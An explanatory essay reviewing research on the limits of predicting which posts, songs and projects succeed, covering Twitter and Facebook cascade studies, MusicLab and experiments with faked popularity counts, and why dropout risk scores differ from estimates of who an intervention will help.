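In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to predict how many retweets a link would get on Twitter. They collected tweets from February 2015 that linked to 100 popular English-language websites, removed likely spam, and counted retweets until the end of March. This gave them 852 million tweets from about 51 million users. They trained their models on the first three weeks of February and tested them on the last week.

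The models used each tweet's subject, the website it linked to, the time it was posted, and the average number of retweets for earlier tweets with the same link. They also used the poster's number of followers, time on Twitter, usual topics, and average number of retweets over their last 200 tweets.

| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| Everything about the link, including its past success | well below 0.05 |
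| Basic facts about the poster, such as followers | almost 0.2 |
| Adding the poster's past success | 0.42 |
| The same, using only tweets with complete information | 0.48 |

An R² of 0.48 reduces the typical prediction error by about 28 percent. The poster's past success alone predicted success almost as well as all the variables together. An earlier Twitter study by Bakshy and colleagues reached an R² of 0.34 and also found that past success was the most useful variable. Its predictions were almost exactly right on average but badly wrong for many individual posts.

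Martin and colleagues argue that much of the remaining error is probably chance, since adding more variables hardly improved the predictions. The scores alone don't establish this, because the models had data on whether a link led to a comedy video, for example, but not on whether the video was funny. However, the past success of the same link should partly reflect how funny the video was, and including it barely helped either.

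### What a perfectly informed forecaster would miss

The researchers simulated cascades on a network of 7 million accounts, a few of which had enormous followings. In each simulation, one account posted something, each of its followers reshared it with a fixed probability, their followers did the same, and so on until the resharing stopped. They defined a post's appeal as its reproduction number, the average number of new sharers that each sharer brought in. They repeated each combination of poster and appeal 1,000 times, for 8 billion simulations in all, to see how much the results varied through luck alone.

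If all posts were equally appealing, a forecaster who knew everything except the luck could reach an R² of about 0.93. If the reproduction number averaged 0.2 and varied by 15 percent from post to post, she could reach only 0.60, even though she knew each post's appeal exactly.

It seems odd that differences she knows about should make her forecasts worse. Martin and colleagues suggest that more varied posts include more highly appealing ones, whose cascades are larger and more erratic. A simpler model shows how this can happen. Suppose each sharer brings in a random number of new sharers, following a Poisson distribution with an average of R. For R below 1, the size of the cascade has:

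average = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

variance = R ÷ (1 − R)³

When R is 0.5, the average cascade has 2 sharers, and forecasts typically miss by 2 as well. When R is 0.9, the average is 10 and forecasts typically miss by 30, so even a forecaster who knows R exactly will be far off on many posts. On a network like Twitter's, cascade sizes already become erratic at lower values of R, because a single reshare by a huge account can reach millions of people.

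Real forecasters also have to estimate a post's appeal. In simulations with a reproduction number of 0.3, the ceiling on predictability was about 0.8 when these estimates were typically off by 20 percent, and below 0.6 when they were off by 30 percent. Most publishers probably can't estimate a post's appeal that accurately.

These ceilings are not far above the real score of 0.48, but that is only weak evidence that the real models were near their limit. Nobody knows how much appeal varies on Twitter, and the simulation left out factors such as people's limited attention. Martin and colleagues accept that a more realistic model might give different numbers.

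### One dataset, several answers

In *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) reanalyzed the same tweets with one simple model, which used only the poster's past success. They varied which tweets to include, what to predict about them, and how to score the predictions. A researcher who predicted the size of every cascade and reported R² would conclude that 60 percent of the variance was unexplained. Another who used only some of the tweets, predicted whether each would succeed, and reported AUC could call the predictions "extremely accurate".

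AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. A model can have a high AUC even when most of the posts it flags will fail. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts become hits, and a model flags 80 of the hits and 5 percent of the other 9,900 posts. Its AUC could easily be 0.96, but only 14 percent of the 575 posts it flags become hits.

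Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers split their data. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) reports that most papers on cascades assign posts to training and test sets at random rather than by date. A model can then learn from next week's posts how to predict this week's, which no real forecaster could do. Even a little of this leakage can inflate a model's score or change which model appears best. Martin and colleagues avoided it by testing on the last week of the month.

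### Will this photo's reshares double?

*Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) tested models on 150,572 public photos that people had uploaded to Facebook in June 2013 and that had at least five reshares within 28 days. Given data on the first five reshares, a model had to predict whether the photo would reach ten.

The researchers chose to predict whether a photo's reshares would double, because a guess would be right about half the time. Among photos with at least k reshares, the fraction that reach a larger number x is roughly k ÷ x, so about half reach 2k. Because this holds for any k, the researchers could test whether photos become more predictable as they spread.

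With everything it knew about the first five reshares, their model was right 79.5 percent of the time.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Speed of early views and reshares | 78% |
| Who had reshared the photo | 73% |
| Shape of the early cascade | 67% |
| Who had posted it | 64% |
| The photo and its caption | 56% |

Predictions were more accurate when the model had more reshares to work from. It was easier to tell whether a photo with 25 reshares would get another 25 than whether a photo with five would get another five. In a separate test on photos that all reached at least 100 reshares, accuracy at predicting which would grow largest rose steadily with every reshare observed. But it was harder to tell apart photos that would get 1,000 to 2,000 reshares from their early reshares than photos that would get 100 to 200.

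An accuracy of 79.5 percent and an R² of 0.48 are on different scales. A forecaster who answers 50-50 questions with 79.5 percent confidence every time, and is right 79.5 percent of the time, has an R² of only about 0.35. A model that varies its confidence from photo to photo would have a somewhat higher R². The two studies also predicted different things on different platforms, so comparing their headline numbers can't show whether, or how much, watching a post spread improves predictions.

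Doubling is also a modest success. By the same k ÷ x rule, only about one in a thousand photos with five reshares will reach 5,000. A model that predicts the next doubling well could still be bad at identifying which photo will get that far.

### Why an early lead is informative

A post can spread quickly at first because people like it, because its poster has a large audience, or because of luck. If early success attracts more sharers, even the part of a lead that came from luck will tend to last, so a forecaster doesn't need to know where the lead came from.

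Cheng and colleagues came close to separating a photo's appeal from other influences by studying copies of the same photo uploaded by different people. The copies' success varied widely, as the same song's did across MusicLab's parallel worlds. Yet from the start of ten copies' cascades, their model picked the one that would become largest 49.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Since the photos were identical, their appeal couldn't explain this. Early speed was again the best predictor, though it presumably depended partly on who had posted each copy and when.

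Watching a post spread is not always a better way to predict its success than testing its appeal in advance. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the MusicLab data in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* to see how well the first 30 visitors' choices predicted everyone else's. They compared this with how closely a song's success in the influence worlds matched its share among people who chose alone.

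| Correlation with a song's success | Songs in random order | Songs sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 visitors | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| People who chose alone | 0.74 | 0.56 |

When influence was weak, a record company could have predicted a song's success better by asking people who hadn't seen the download counts than by watching what early visitors downloaded. Thirty visitors made only about 35 downloads among 48 songs, so their choices were a very noisy guide. When influence was strong, even thirty early visitors were the better guide, because later visitors saw the songs they had downloaded most at the top of the list.

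Hashemi and colleagues also ran a version of MusicLab with 13 language models as the audience. Each simulated listener picked four songs from 48 titles, read their lyrics, and decided which to recommend. Correlations between the first 30 listeners' choices and later ones ranged from 0.76 to 0.998. These models may follow the crowd more than people do, but the comparison is uneven because each simulated listener could recommend up to four songs and so left more evidence than a typical MusicLab visitor.

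Researchers can also predict how far a post will spread through a simulated audience without watching it spread. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), language-model agents decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. The researchers measured how a single agent responded in different social surroundings, and could then calculate how far the post would spread through a whole network. But they knew the exact network and could question the same agent as often as they liked, which no platform can do with its users.

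### Do models that read the post do better?

Cheng's model had little information about a photo beyond whether it showed things like food or a landmark, and Martin's used only a link's subject and record. A language model can process the post itself, so it might pick up information those models missed.

*The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of posts on Reddit, a site made up of topic-based communities. Each post linked to a YouTube video under a title the user chose. The researchers matched posts by community and time, and had a model predict from the titles which post in each pair had done better.

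OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 60 percent of the time for pairs whose videos had similar view counts. BERT, a much older and smaller language model that the researchers trained on thousands of these pairs, was right 73 percent of the time. Training on examples of what had worked on Reddit was evidently more useful than GPT-4o's broader training.

Titles contain useful information, but Hu and colleagues had removed most of the other differences between the posts. A good title can determine which of two otherwise similar posts does better and still explain little of the difference in success between a celebrity's post and a stranger's. Chance also played a part. In one pair about the band Green Day, BERT gave both titles high scores, but one post did far better, a gap the researchers attribute to early visibility.

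Other recent studies also favour information about spread over text alone:

- *DREAMS* (2026) tried to predict engagement with misinformation. RoBERTa, an older language model that saw only the text, missed by 70 percent on average, while forecasting models such as LSTM and Mamba missed by between 19 and 48 percent.
- *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (2026) compared Reddit posts with topics that were trending at the time. The hits its model found hardest to identify had spread through a community's own humour, through outrage, or because people found them relatable.

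These results don't show how well the best language models could do. Hashemi and colleagues list GPT-4o's score on a general index of AI ability as 11 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's as 48. A stronger model that had also been given thousands of past posts from a community might well beat BERT.

A fair test of whether a language model can predict a post's success should use posts published after the model's training ended. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' judgments of how popular something is largely reflect how often it appeared in their training text. A model that appears to predict a hit from 2022 may have been trained on text about it.

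### Picking a winner after it starts winning

Even a very accurate forecast based on early shares comes too late to help someone create the post. Martin and colleagues give the example of a film's opening weekend, which predicts its total takings well. A studio that has seen those figures can still change its advertising, but it has already made the film. A forecast made before release could help the studio choose which film to make if it relied on causes of success that the studio can change. On Twitter, however, the best predictor was the poster's past success, which the poster can't change when writing a new tweet.

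Watching posts spread can still be useful to someone who doesn't mind which one succeeds. A publisher with ten versions of an advertisement could release them all, see which spreads fastest, and spend the rest of its budget on that one, though it would have to make and release the other nine too.

Watching early shares is much less useful to someone who wants a particular post to succeed. Suppose a health agency posts an explanation of a new vaccine on the same day that nine other people post jokes about it. Early shares may show that one of the jokes will probably spread furthest, but they don't show how to get people to share the explanation instead. An author with one finished novel has no other versions to compare, and she sees sales figures only after she has published it.

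## Can whoever controls the popularity figures choose the winner?

A health agency that wants people to share its explanation of a vaccine can do little more than post it. The company that runs the site decides whether visitors see how popular each post is, what order the posts appear in and, if it is willing to lie, which numbers appear beside them. In MusicLab, Salganik and colleagues gave eight separate crowds the same 48 songs. Early downloads, which came partly from luck, influenced what later visitors chose, and a faked lead might influence people just as much.

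### Turning the chart upside down

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested this in a new round of the music market with 12,207 participants. They let early visitors download songs until a true ranking formed. Then they reversed the counts, giving the most downloaded song the count of the least downloaded, the runner-up the count of the second-to-last, and so on. Later visitors saw these false counts, which rose with each new download. For comparison, the researchers left the counts alone in another world.

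For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Songs that few people had wanted did well once they seemed popular, and songs people had liked did worse once they seemed unpopular. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so the market as a whole did not settle into the reversed order. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs in total when the counts were false.

A website owner who tried to keep the best song unpopular would therefore have failed, given enough time. One who promoted a weak song could have gained it many extra downloads, but the site would have had fewer downloads overall.

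### Listening and downloading

MusicLab's visitors chose which songs to play and then whether to download them. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the original data and concluded that the download counts affected which songs people played, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it.

Their model has two steps. A listener picks a song to play with a probability proportional to

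vᵢ × (α × Aᵢ + Dᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the visibility of the song's position on the screen, Aᵢ is how strongly its title attracts people who see no download counts, and Dᵢ is its number of downloads so far. The constant α sets the weight of the titles' appeal relative to downloads. After playing the song, the listener downloads it with a fixed probability qᵢ, which the researchers estimated from people who had seen no counts.

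When the songs appeared in a grid in random order, the best fit for α was 900, meaning that, leaving position aside, the download counts began to outweigh the titles after about 900 downloads. When the songs appeared in a column sorted by downloads, the best fit was 200. Each world had about 1,000 downloads by the end, so the counts outweighed the titles for very little of the first experiment but most of the second.

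The model reproduced the sorted market closely. Its simulated worlds had an average Gini coefficient of 0.52, compared with 0.51 in the real ones, and an unpredictability of 0.012, compared with 0.0127. This is decent evidence that the counts worked mainly by getting songs heard. It doesn't prove that the counts had no effect on downloading once a song was played, because the researchers chose α to match these same figures and a small effect could easily be missed. The researchers also point out that songs with attractive titles were no more likely to be downloaded once played, but that comparison comes from people who saw no counts.

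The model helps explain what happened when Salganik and Watts inverted the ranking. Suppose the false counts give a good song 5 downloads and a poor song 50. Listeners download the good song 60 percent of the times they play it, and the poor one 30 percent. If they choose what to play purely by the counts, the good song will catch up when each has roughly 500 downloads. If the good song's download rate is only 45 percent, it won't catch up until each has roughly 5,000. An outstanding song can therefore recover during an experiment, while one that is merely better than its rival may not. Recovery would be faster if attractive titles also drew listeners, since the owner hasn't faked those, and slower if the list were sorted by the false counts.

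The same example shows why false counts reduce total downloads. With the false counts, ten listeners at first play the poor song for every one who plays the good song, so 100 plays lead to about 33 downloads. If the counts were reversed, 100 plays would lead to about 57.

Krumme and colleagues also ran their simulation for much longer than the real experiment. After 100,000 plays in the sorted market, listeners were finding better songs, downloading about 51 per 100 plays, up from 39. But the crowds still didn't agree with one another on which songs were the biggest hits, and unpredictability fell only from 0.012 to 0.0083. When listeners couldn't see the counts, it fell almost to zero.

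### Giving strangers a head start

Nobody in MusicLab had much to gain or lose. Van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, helped randomly chosen people on four real websites and tracked how they did afterwards. University College London's announcement, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), gives the success rates.

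| Website and sample | Random help | Later success | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter, 200 new projects | A donation | At least one further donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions, 305 product reviews | A "very helpful" rating | Rated "very helpful" within two weeks | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia, 521 very active editors | An award | Another award within five months | 31% | 40% |
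| Change.org, 200 petitions | 12 signatures | At least one further signature | 52% | 66% |

Because the researchers chose whom to help at random, the helped projects were not better to begin with. Healy (2014) quotes the paper's average gains in *success breeds success up to a point*. Kickstarter projects that received a donation from the researchers got 2.49 further donations on average, compared with 1.11 for the others. Reviews that received a rating got 14.9 further positive ratings, compared with 11.4 for the others.

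The four results don't all have the same explanation. The researchers gave ratings only to reviews they already considered very helpful, so their experiment doesn't show that a false rating can make a bad review succeed. On Wikipedia, an award may also lead an editor to do more work. In an earlier experiment, *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, an award raised the median productivity of very active editors by 60 percent compared with the control group. Some editors may therefore have received later awards for extra work, not because people were following the crowd.

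The researchers then tested whether more help would bring more success. They gave some Kickstarter projects nothing, some a single donation of 1 percent of their goal, and others four such donations from separate donors. Of the projects with no help, 32 percent later received money from someone else. One donation raised this to 74 percent. Four donations raised it to 87 percent, but the further increase was small enough to be due to chance. One of the researchers, Soong Moon Kang, said that the initial boost is what matters and that it matters most to people who start with very little. So someone who donates to influence which projects succeed will get less for her money by backing those that already have some support.

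The petition result was the weakest. The helped petitions gained 2.32 further signatures on average and the others 1.74, a difference that could have been due to chance. *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) reports a follow-up experiment in which the researchers posted 400 petitions of their own. All asked American state governments to tax the rich, with small variations in the tax and the argument. Sixty students and staff who supported the petitions provided the first signatures, and the researchers varied how many each petition got.

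| Signatures at the start | Average signatures from outsiders |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 23 | 0.51 |
| 41 | 0.62 |
| 59 | 0.81 |

These averages exclude people who signed more than one of the petitions, including one person who signed 321. The researchers estimate that about 150 initial signatures attract one more. The content of the petition made a bigger difference. Asking for a tax on millionaires instead of a higher capital gains tax had the same effect as about 60 initial signatures.

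The effect may look small partly because every petition started with at least five signatures. On Kickstarter, going from no donors to one made most of the difference. The petitions also had too few signatures to reach the site's list of popular petitions, so a higher count didn't bring more visitors, and the experiment measured only how people who had already found a petition reacted to the count.

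The researchers think the effect is too small to matter much even for far more popular petitions. That depends on whether early signatures add a fixed number of later ones or multiply the rate at which people sign. The increase from 0.47 to 0.81 is about 70 percent, which would matter a great deal to a petition that would otherwise attract 10,000 people. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* interprets the four 2014 experiments as evidence for multiplication, because help raised later success by a factor that stayed mostly stable over time. It cites a similar result for a European grant competition, in which applicants just above the funding threshold later won about twice as much money as those just below it. But the petitions in this experiment attracted less than one signature each on average, so the results don't show what would happen to a popular one.

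### One false vote

*Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) summarises a much larger experiment, which Taylor ran with Lev Muchnik and Sinan Aral on a website where people vote comments up or down. The experiment tested the smallest possible intervention, a single false vote. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, the researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 new comments to receive one false up-vote, one false down-vote, or neither.

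The false up-vote raised comments' final scores by 25 percent on average. The false down-vote had no lasting effect on the average score. It made some later readers more likely to vote the comment down and others more likely to vote it up, apparently to correct what they saw as an unfair vote. These reactions roughly cancelled out. The site's users also tended to vote up more than down, so anything that drew attention to a comment was likely to help it.

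An owner who tried to sink a comment with one false down-vote would therefore probably have failed. Fifty might have worked better, especially on a site that hides unpopular comments, but this experiment didn't test that.

The up-votes also suggest that popularity affects more than what people look at. The researchers could follow the same users over time, so they checked whether a false vote changed who voted or how they voted. They found little sign that it attracted a different kind of voter, but it did change the proportion of up-votes that users gave. Taylor concludes that a change of opinion explains at least a significant part of the effect. Voting takes one click and tells other people what you think, whereas a MusicLab visitor downloaded a song to keep. It seems plausible that people follow the crowd more readily when they vote than when they choose something for themselves, though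 neither study compared the two.

### Changing the order of the list

Salganik and Watts falsified the counts, but an owner can also keep the counts accurate and change the order of the items. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2015) compares ways of ordering the songs in a simulated market based on Krumme's model.

One method was to sort the songs by downloads, as MusicLab had done. But a song can have many downloads simply because many people have played it. Suppose listeners have played song A 100 times and downloaded it 30 times, and have played song B 20 times and downloaded it 12 times. Sorting by downloads puts A on top, even though people who play B are twice as likely to download it.

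The alternative, which the researchers call performance ranking, chooses the order that should produce the most downloads from the next visitor. If the top position gets twice as much attention as the one below it, and we ignore the titles, putting A on top leads to about 35 downloads per 100 plays, compared with about 43 for putting B on top. With 50 songs there are far too many possible orders to check one by one, but the researchers proved that a computer can find the best one quickly.

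Performance ranking depends on a song's popularity as well as how often listeners download it after playing it. A popular but mediocre song takes plays away from better ones, so it ranks below less popular songs that are just as mediocre. The website doesn't know the download rates at first, so in the simulations it estimated them from ten trial plays of each song and updated the estimates as more people listened.

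The researchers repeatedly simulated 20,000 plays of 50 songs. When attractive titles were no more common among good songs than bad ones, sorting the songs by downloads sometimes left the best song with very few downloads and sometimes made a mediocre song a hit. With performance ranking instead, the best song got about ten times as many downloads as the others, and the results hardly varied between runs, even though listeners still saw the download counts and followed them. Even putting the songs in random order, with the counts visible, created little unpredictability.

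The researchers also tried an extreme case in which the best songs had the least attractive titles. Under performance ranking, the best song did not always win, but one of the best four always did. The winner varied from run to run because these four songs were almost equally good and had almost equally attractive titles.

Therefore, how predictable a market is depends partly on how the songs are displayed. The two methods differed only in the order of the list; the songs and listeners were the same. Yet a forecaster who found one simulated market impossible to predict could have predicted the other rather well.

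An obvious weakness of this evidence is that no people took part. The simulated listeners followed Krumme's model exactly, all shared the same tastes, and never encountered new songs. Each run was also about eight times as long as a real MusicLab world. The original experiments provide some evidence from real people, because sorting the songs by downloads seemed to make the market less predictable. But nobody has shown in MusicLab that a cleverer order would make it more predictable.

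Performance ranking, which made success more predictable, also made it even more unequal than sorting by downloads did, because it directed so many listeners to one song. A website owner who wanted predictable results and a living for many musicians would have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

### Better odds or a certain win

An owner who uses performance ranking can be fairly confident that the best song will win, but listeners determine which song that is by what they download, and she has to find out from them. If people rarely download her favourite after hearing it, this method will push it down the list.

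The experiments suggest that someone who controls the popularity figures can improve a favourite's chances but can't be sure it will win. In the 2014 experiment, researchers donated to some Kickstarter projects and not others. If we picked one project at random from each group, there would be about a 43 percent chance that only the project with the researchers' donation would attract another donor, and about a 12 percent chance that only the other project would. In the remaining 45 percent of cases, either both would or neither would. That is a large advantage for a small gift, but attracting one more donor is a long way from reaching the funding goal or beating every other project on the site.

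Multiplying an unattractive project's chances also has limited value. If a head start doubles the rate at which donors arrive, a project that would have had 5 donors gets 10 and still loses to one that gets 50 without help.

An owner has a further advantage over an outsider because she can keep intervening. Salganik and Watts changed the counts once and then let visitors correct them. In Krumme's model, if an owner permanently puts her favourite in a position twice as visible as its rival's, it should win in the long run unless the rival's listeners are more than twice as likely as the favourite's to download what they hear. Even then, the favourite may stay ahead for a long time. The owner could also remove the rival from the site, which would prevent the self-correction that van de Rijt described.

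Nobody has run the permanent version of this experiment on real listeners, so any estimate of how far an owner could push a weak song rests on calculation. Her influence would also be limited to her own site, since listeners could still hear about the rival from a friend or on the radio.

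## Does knowing who is at risk show whom advice will help?

A school counsellor has limited time, so she has to choose which students to see. Many schools use a model to predict who will drop out and start with the students it ranks as most at risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than half of American public schools had some kind of early warning system by the 2014–15 school year.

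A risk score estimates how likely a student is to drop out if the school does nothing new, but it doesn't show how much a conversation with the counsellor would change that likelihood.

### Four groups of students

Suppose a college has 4,000 students in four groups of 1,000, and its staff have time to phone 1,000 of them with a reminder to enrol for next year. Suppose it also knows exactly how many students in each group would drop out with and without a call.

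| Group of 1,000 students | Dropouts without a call | Dropouts with a call | Dropouts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have almost stopped attending | 700 | 690 | 10 |
| Can't afford the fees | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| Attend but miss deadlines | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Doing well | 50 | 40 | 10 |

Staff prevent 10 dropouts if they call the group at highest risk, 100 if they call the students who miss deadlines, and about 35 if they call 1,000 students chosen at random. So a college that used a perfectly accurate risk score to choose whom to call would prevent fewer dropouts than one that chose at random.

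Many of the students who have almost stopped attending may have found full-time jobs, and a phone call won't change that. The students who miss deadlines want to come back and need someone to remind them.

The best group to help also depends on the kind of help. If the college offered emergency grants instead of phone calls, the students who can't afford the fees might benefit most. Each student's risk of dropping out is the same in both cases, so a risk score can't show who should get a call and who should get a grant.

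Risk limits how much a call can reduce dropout. If 50 students in a group would drop out without a call, calling everyone in the group can prevent at most 50 dropouts. A very low risk is therefore a good reason to leave a student off the list, but a high risk isn't enough to put a student at the top.

### Nobody can observe the effect on one student

A real college couldn't fill in the table's last column for each student, because it never sees the same student both with and without a call. It can only compare the average outcomes of students who got a call and students who didn't.

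Even a perfect experiment would not show how many students the calls helped or harmed. Among the students who miss deadlines, the calls cut dropouts from 300 to 200. They may have kept 100 students in college and made no difference to the rest, or they may have kept 200 who would have left and annoyed 100 others into leaving. Both possibilities produce the same totals, so a larger experiment couldn't tell them apart.

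Researchers can estimate the average effect among people with the same recorded characteristics, which statisticians call the conditional average treatment effect:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here X is what the college knows about a student, such as her age and grades, and Y(1) and Y(0) are her outcomes with and without the call.

These effects are harder to estimate than risks. If 1,000 students miss deadlines, a college could estimate the group's risk to within about 3 percentage points. If it called a random half of them, it could estimate the effect of the call only to within about 5 points. It could estimate the difference in effect between this group and the students who can't afford the fees only to within about 8 points, a margin as large as the true difference. The college can also estimate risks from old records, but measuring effects reliably usually means withholding help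 from some students at random.

### Wisconsin's early warning system

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave schools a score estimating each middle school student's chance of finishing high school on time. The model used more than 40 facts, including test scores, family income, race and the size of the school. The state labelled about 11 percent of students high-risk and 6 percent moderate-risk, and advised schools to look at the high-risk students first.

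Perdomo and colleagues compared the risk scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they later graduated on time. Nearly 97 percent of the low-risk students did, as did 83 percent of the moderate-risk students and just under 70 percent of the high-risk students. The scores had an AUC of 0.80, where random guessing would give 0.5.

The difference between this accuracy and the poor predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge is smaller than the researchers' contrast suggests. The graduation rates for the three labels imply an R² of only about 0.12, though the full scores would probably predict somewhat better. Most of the students labelled high-risk graduated on time, and only about half of all the students who didn't had been given that label. Any help that worked would also have made the scores look less accurate.

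The scores were also less fair than their overall accuracy suggests. White students with a score of about 0.35 and non-white students with a score of about 0.6 were equally likely to graduate, at around 80 percent. A school that started with the lowest-scoring students would have reached these white students first.

Finding out whether the labels helped anyone is harder, because high-risk students differ from other students in many ways. Perdomo and colleagues used regression discontinuity, which compares students just on either side of the cut-off between labels. In most cases, students who scored just below 0.755 were labeled high-risk and those who scored just above it were labeled moderate-risk. The two groups are nearly identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off would probably be due to the label.

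Among 1,888 students very close to the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low-risk label (−2.7 to 7.1). An effect of 5 points would be very valuable, since it is roughly the gap between a below-average Wisconsin school and a very good one. But both intervals include zero, so the results are also compatible with no effect.

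These results apply only to students near a cut-off, so we can learn little from them about a student with a score of 0.2. It is also unclear what schools did in response to the label. Liu and colleagues report that the state never prescribed how schools should act on the scores, or systematically recorded what help students received.

Randomised trials elsewhere have been somewhat more informative about early warning systems, but only over short periods. In a federal trial in 73 schools, about half adopted such a system, and a year later slightly fewer of their students were chronically absent than in the other schools. Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on the other outcomes, such as suspensions and low grade averages, but *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system also reduced course failure.

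### The school predicts almost as well as the student

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything the state knew about each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district, such as budgets and average test scores. They tested both on about 40,000 other students.

Among the 11 percent of students whom the full model ranked most at risk, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent for the model that used no information about individual students. The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so 11 percent is roughly 7,000. If help raises the chance of graduating by 5 points for anyone who isn't already nearly certain to graduate, it will produce about 360 extra graduates whichever model the state uses to choose the 7,000.

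The simpler model does so well because Wisconsin's districts are highly segregated by income. Five high schools out of more than 500 account for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that using data on whole schools was also "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". A state can't give one student smaller classes or better buildings without giving them to others at the school.

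This approach would miss some struggling students in good schools, although counsellors there may have more time for them. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against assuming that the result holds in places such as New York City, where the social geography may be very different.

Their argument is weakest in assuming that help works equally well for both groups. They found no sign that the label's effect varied between kinds of student, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a difference. The students picked by the school-based model had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been closer to graduating and easier to help. The other students may instead have had more to gain. Early warning systems that rank students by risk alone rely on a similar assumption, and an experiment in New York gives a reason to doubt it.

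### Reminders about student aid

American students have to reapply for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the non-profit ideas42 sent randomly chosen community college students extra emails and texts about renewing their applications. In one text, the senders mentioned that many people finish the application in 30 minutes or less, and in another they gave the opening hours of an office where staff would help. The 2017 experiment included 25,167 students and the 2018 one 40,638, and some students presumably took part in both.

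The reminders increased the share of students who applied by the June deadline from 37 to 43 percent in 2017, and from 38 to 50 percent in 2018. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) used these results to work out what would have happened if the university had sent reminders to only half the students, chosen in different ways.

They could do this without a new experiment because the university had assigned the reminders at random. Whichever half of the students a rule selects, both halves include some who got reminders and some who didn't. The researchers used the selected students who got reminders to estimate how that whole half would do with them, and the unselected students who got none to estimate how the other half would do without them. They also kept each student's own result from influencing her place in the ranking.

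One of their rules chose the students least likely to apply without a reminder, as an early warning system would. Another used a causal forest, which repeatedly divides students into groups whose responses to the reminders differ as much as possible, then averages the results of thousands of such divisions. The figures below are for 2017.

| Who gets the reminders | Applied by the deadline | Share of the possible gain |
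|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% | 0 |
| The half least likely to apply | about 38.5% | less than a third |
| A random half | about 40% | half |
| The half with the largest effects, according to the causal forest | 41.2% | 68% |
| The half with the largest effects, according to a simpler model | about 42% | about 75% |
| Everyone | about 43% | all |

Targeting the students at highest risk was therefore worse than choosing at random, as in the invented college. Starting with the students most likely to apply worked well, probably because a text message is a weak prompt that works best on people who are already close to acting.

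The simpler model, which did best, estimated each student's chance of applying without a reminder and assumed that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount. If that multiplier is 1.3, a 5 percent chance of applying rises to 6.4 percent, a 50 percent chance to 56.5 percent, and a 95 percent chance to 96.1 percent. So the model targets reminders mainly at students whose chance of applying is near the middle.

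This crude assumption beat the causal forest, a method designed to find differences in effects, because the forest had to estimate many small differences from noisy data. The simpler model used only one number for the effect of the reminder, along with a prediction of who would apply anyway, which is easier to estimate than differences in effects. Risk scores can therefore help a college find the students who will respond, if it has run an experiment to learn how risk and response are related.

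This experiment measured whether students applied by a non-binding deadline, not whether they stayed in college. Targeting also matters less here than it would for more expensive help, because texts are cheap enough for the university to send to everyone, and Athey and colleagues found no sign that they discouraged any students.

Other programmes may work better for people at high risk. But in a study by Ascarza, cited by Athey and colleagues, a company trying to keep its customers also did considerably worse by targeting those most likely to leave than it would have by targeting those most likely to respond. Responses can also vary far more than they did in New York. *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment* (Knittel and Stolper, 2025) examines a programme that nudged households to save electricity. Households saved 9 kilowatt hours a month on average, but their predicted savings ranged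 from about 1 to 33.

### Can experts guess what will work?

Before the New York experiment, someone could have argued sensibly for texting either the students least likely to apply or those most likely to. An adviser usually has to rely on this kind of judgement, because nobody has tested the advice she is about to give in an experiment.

Researchers have tested such judgements by asking people to predict the results of experiments. The hardest test has come from megastudies, which are very large experiments that test many treatments at once, in the same population and on the same outcome (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022, *A guide to megastudies*). In one megastudy, 30 scientists designed 54 four-week programmes to get members of an American gym chain to exercise more, and tried them on 61,293 people (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021, *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural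 science*).

About 45 percent of the programmes worked, raising weekly gym visits by between 9 and 27 percent. The best one offered members a tiny reward for coming back after they missed a workout. Only 8 percent of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.

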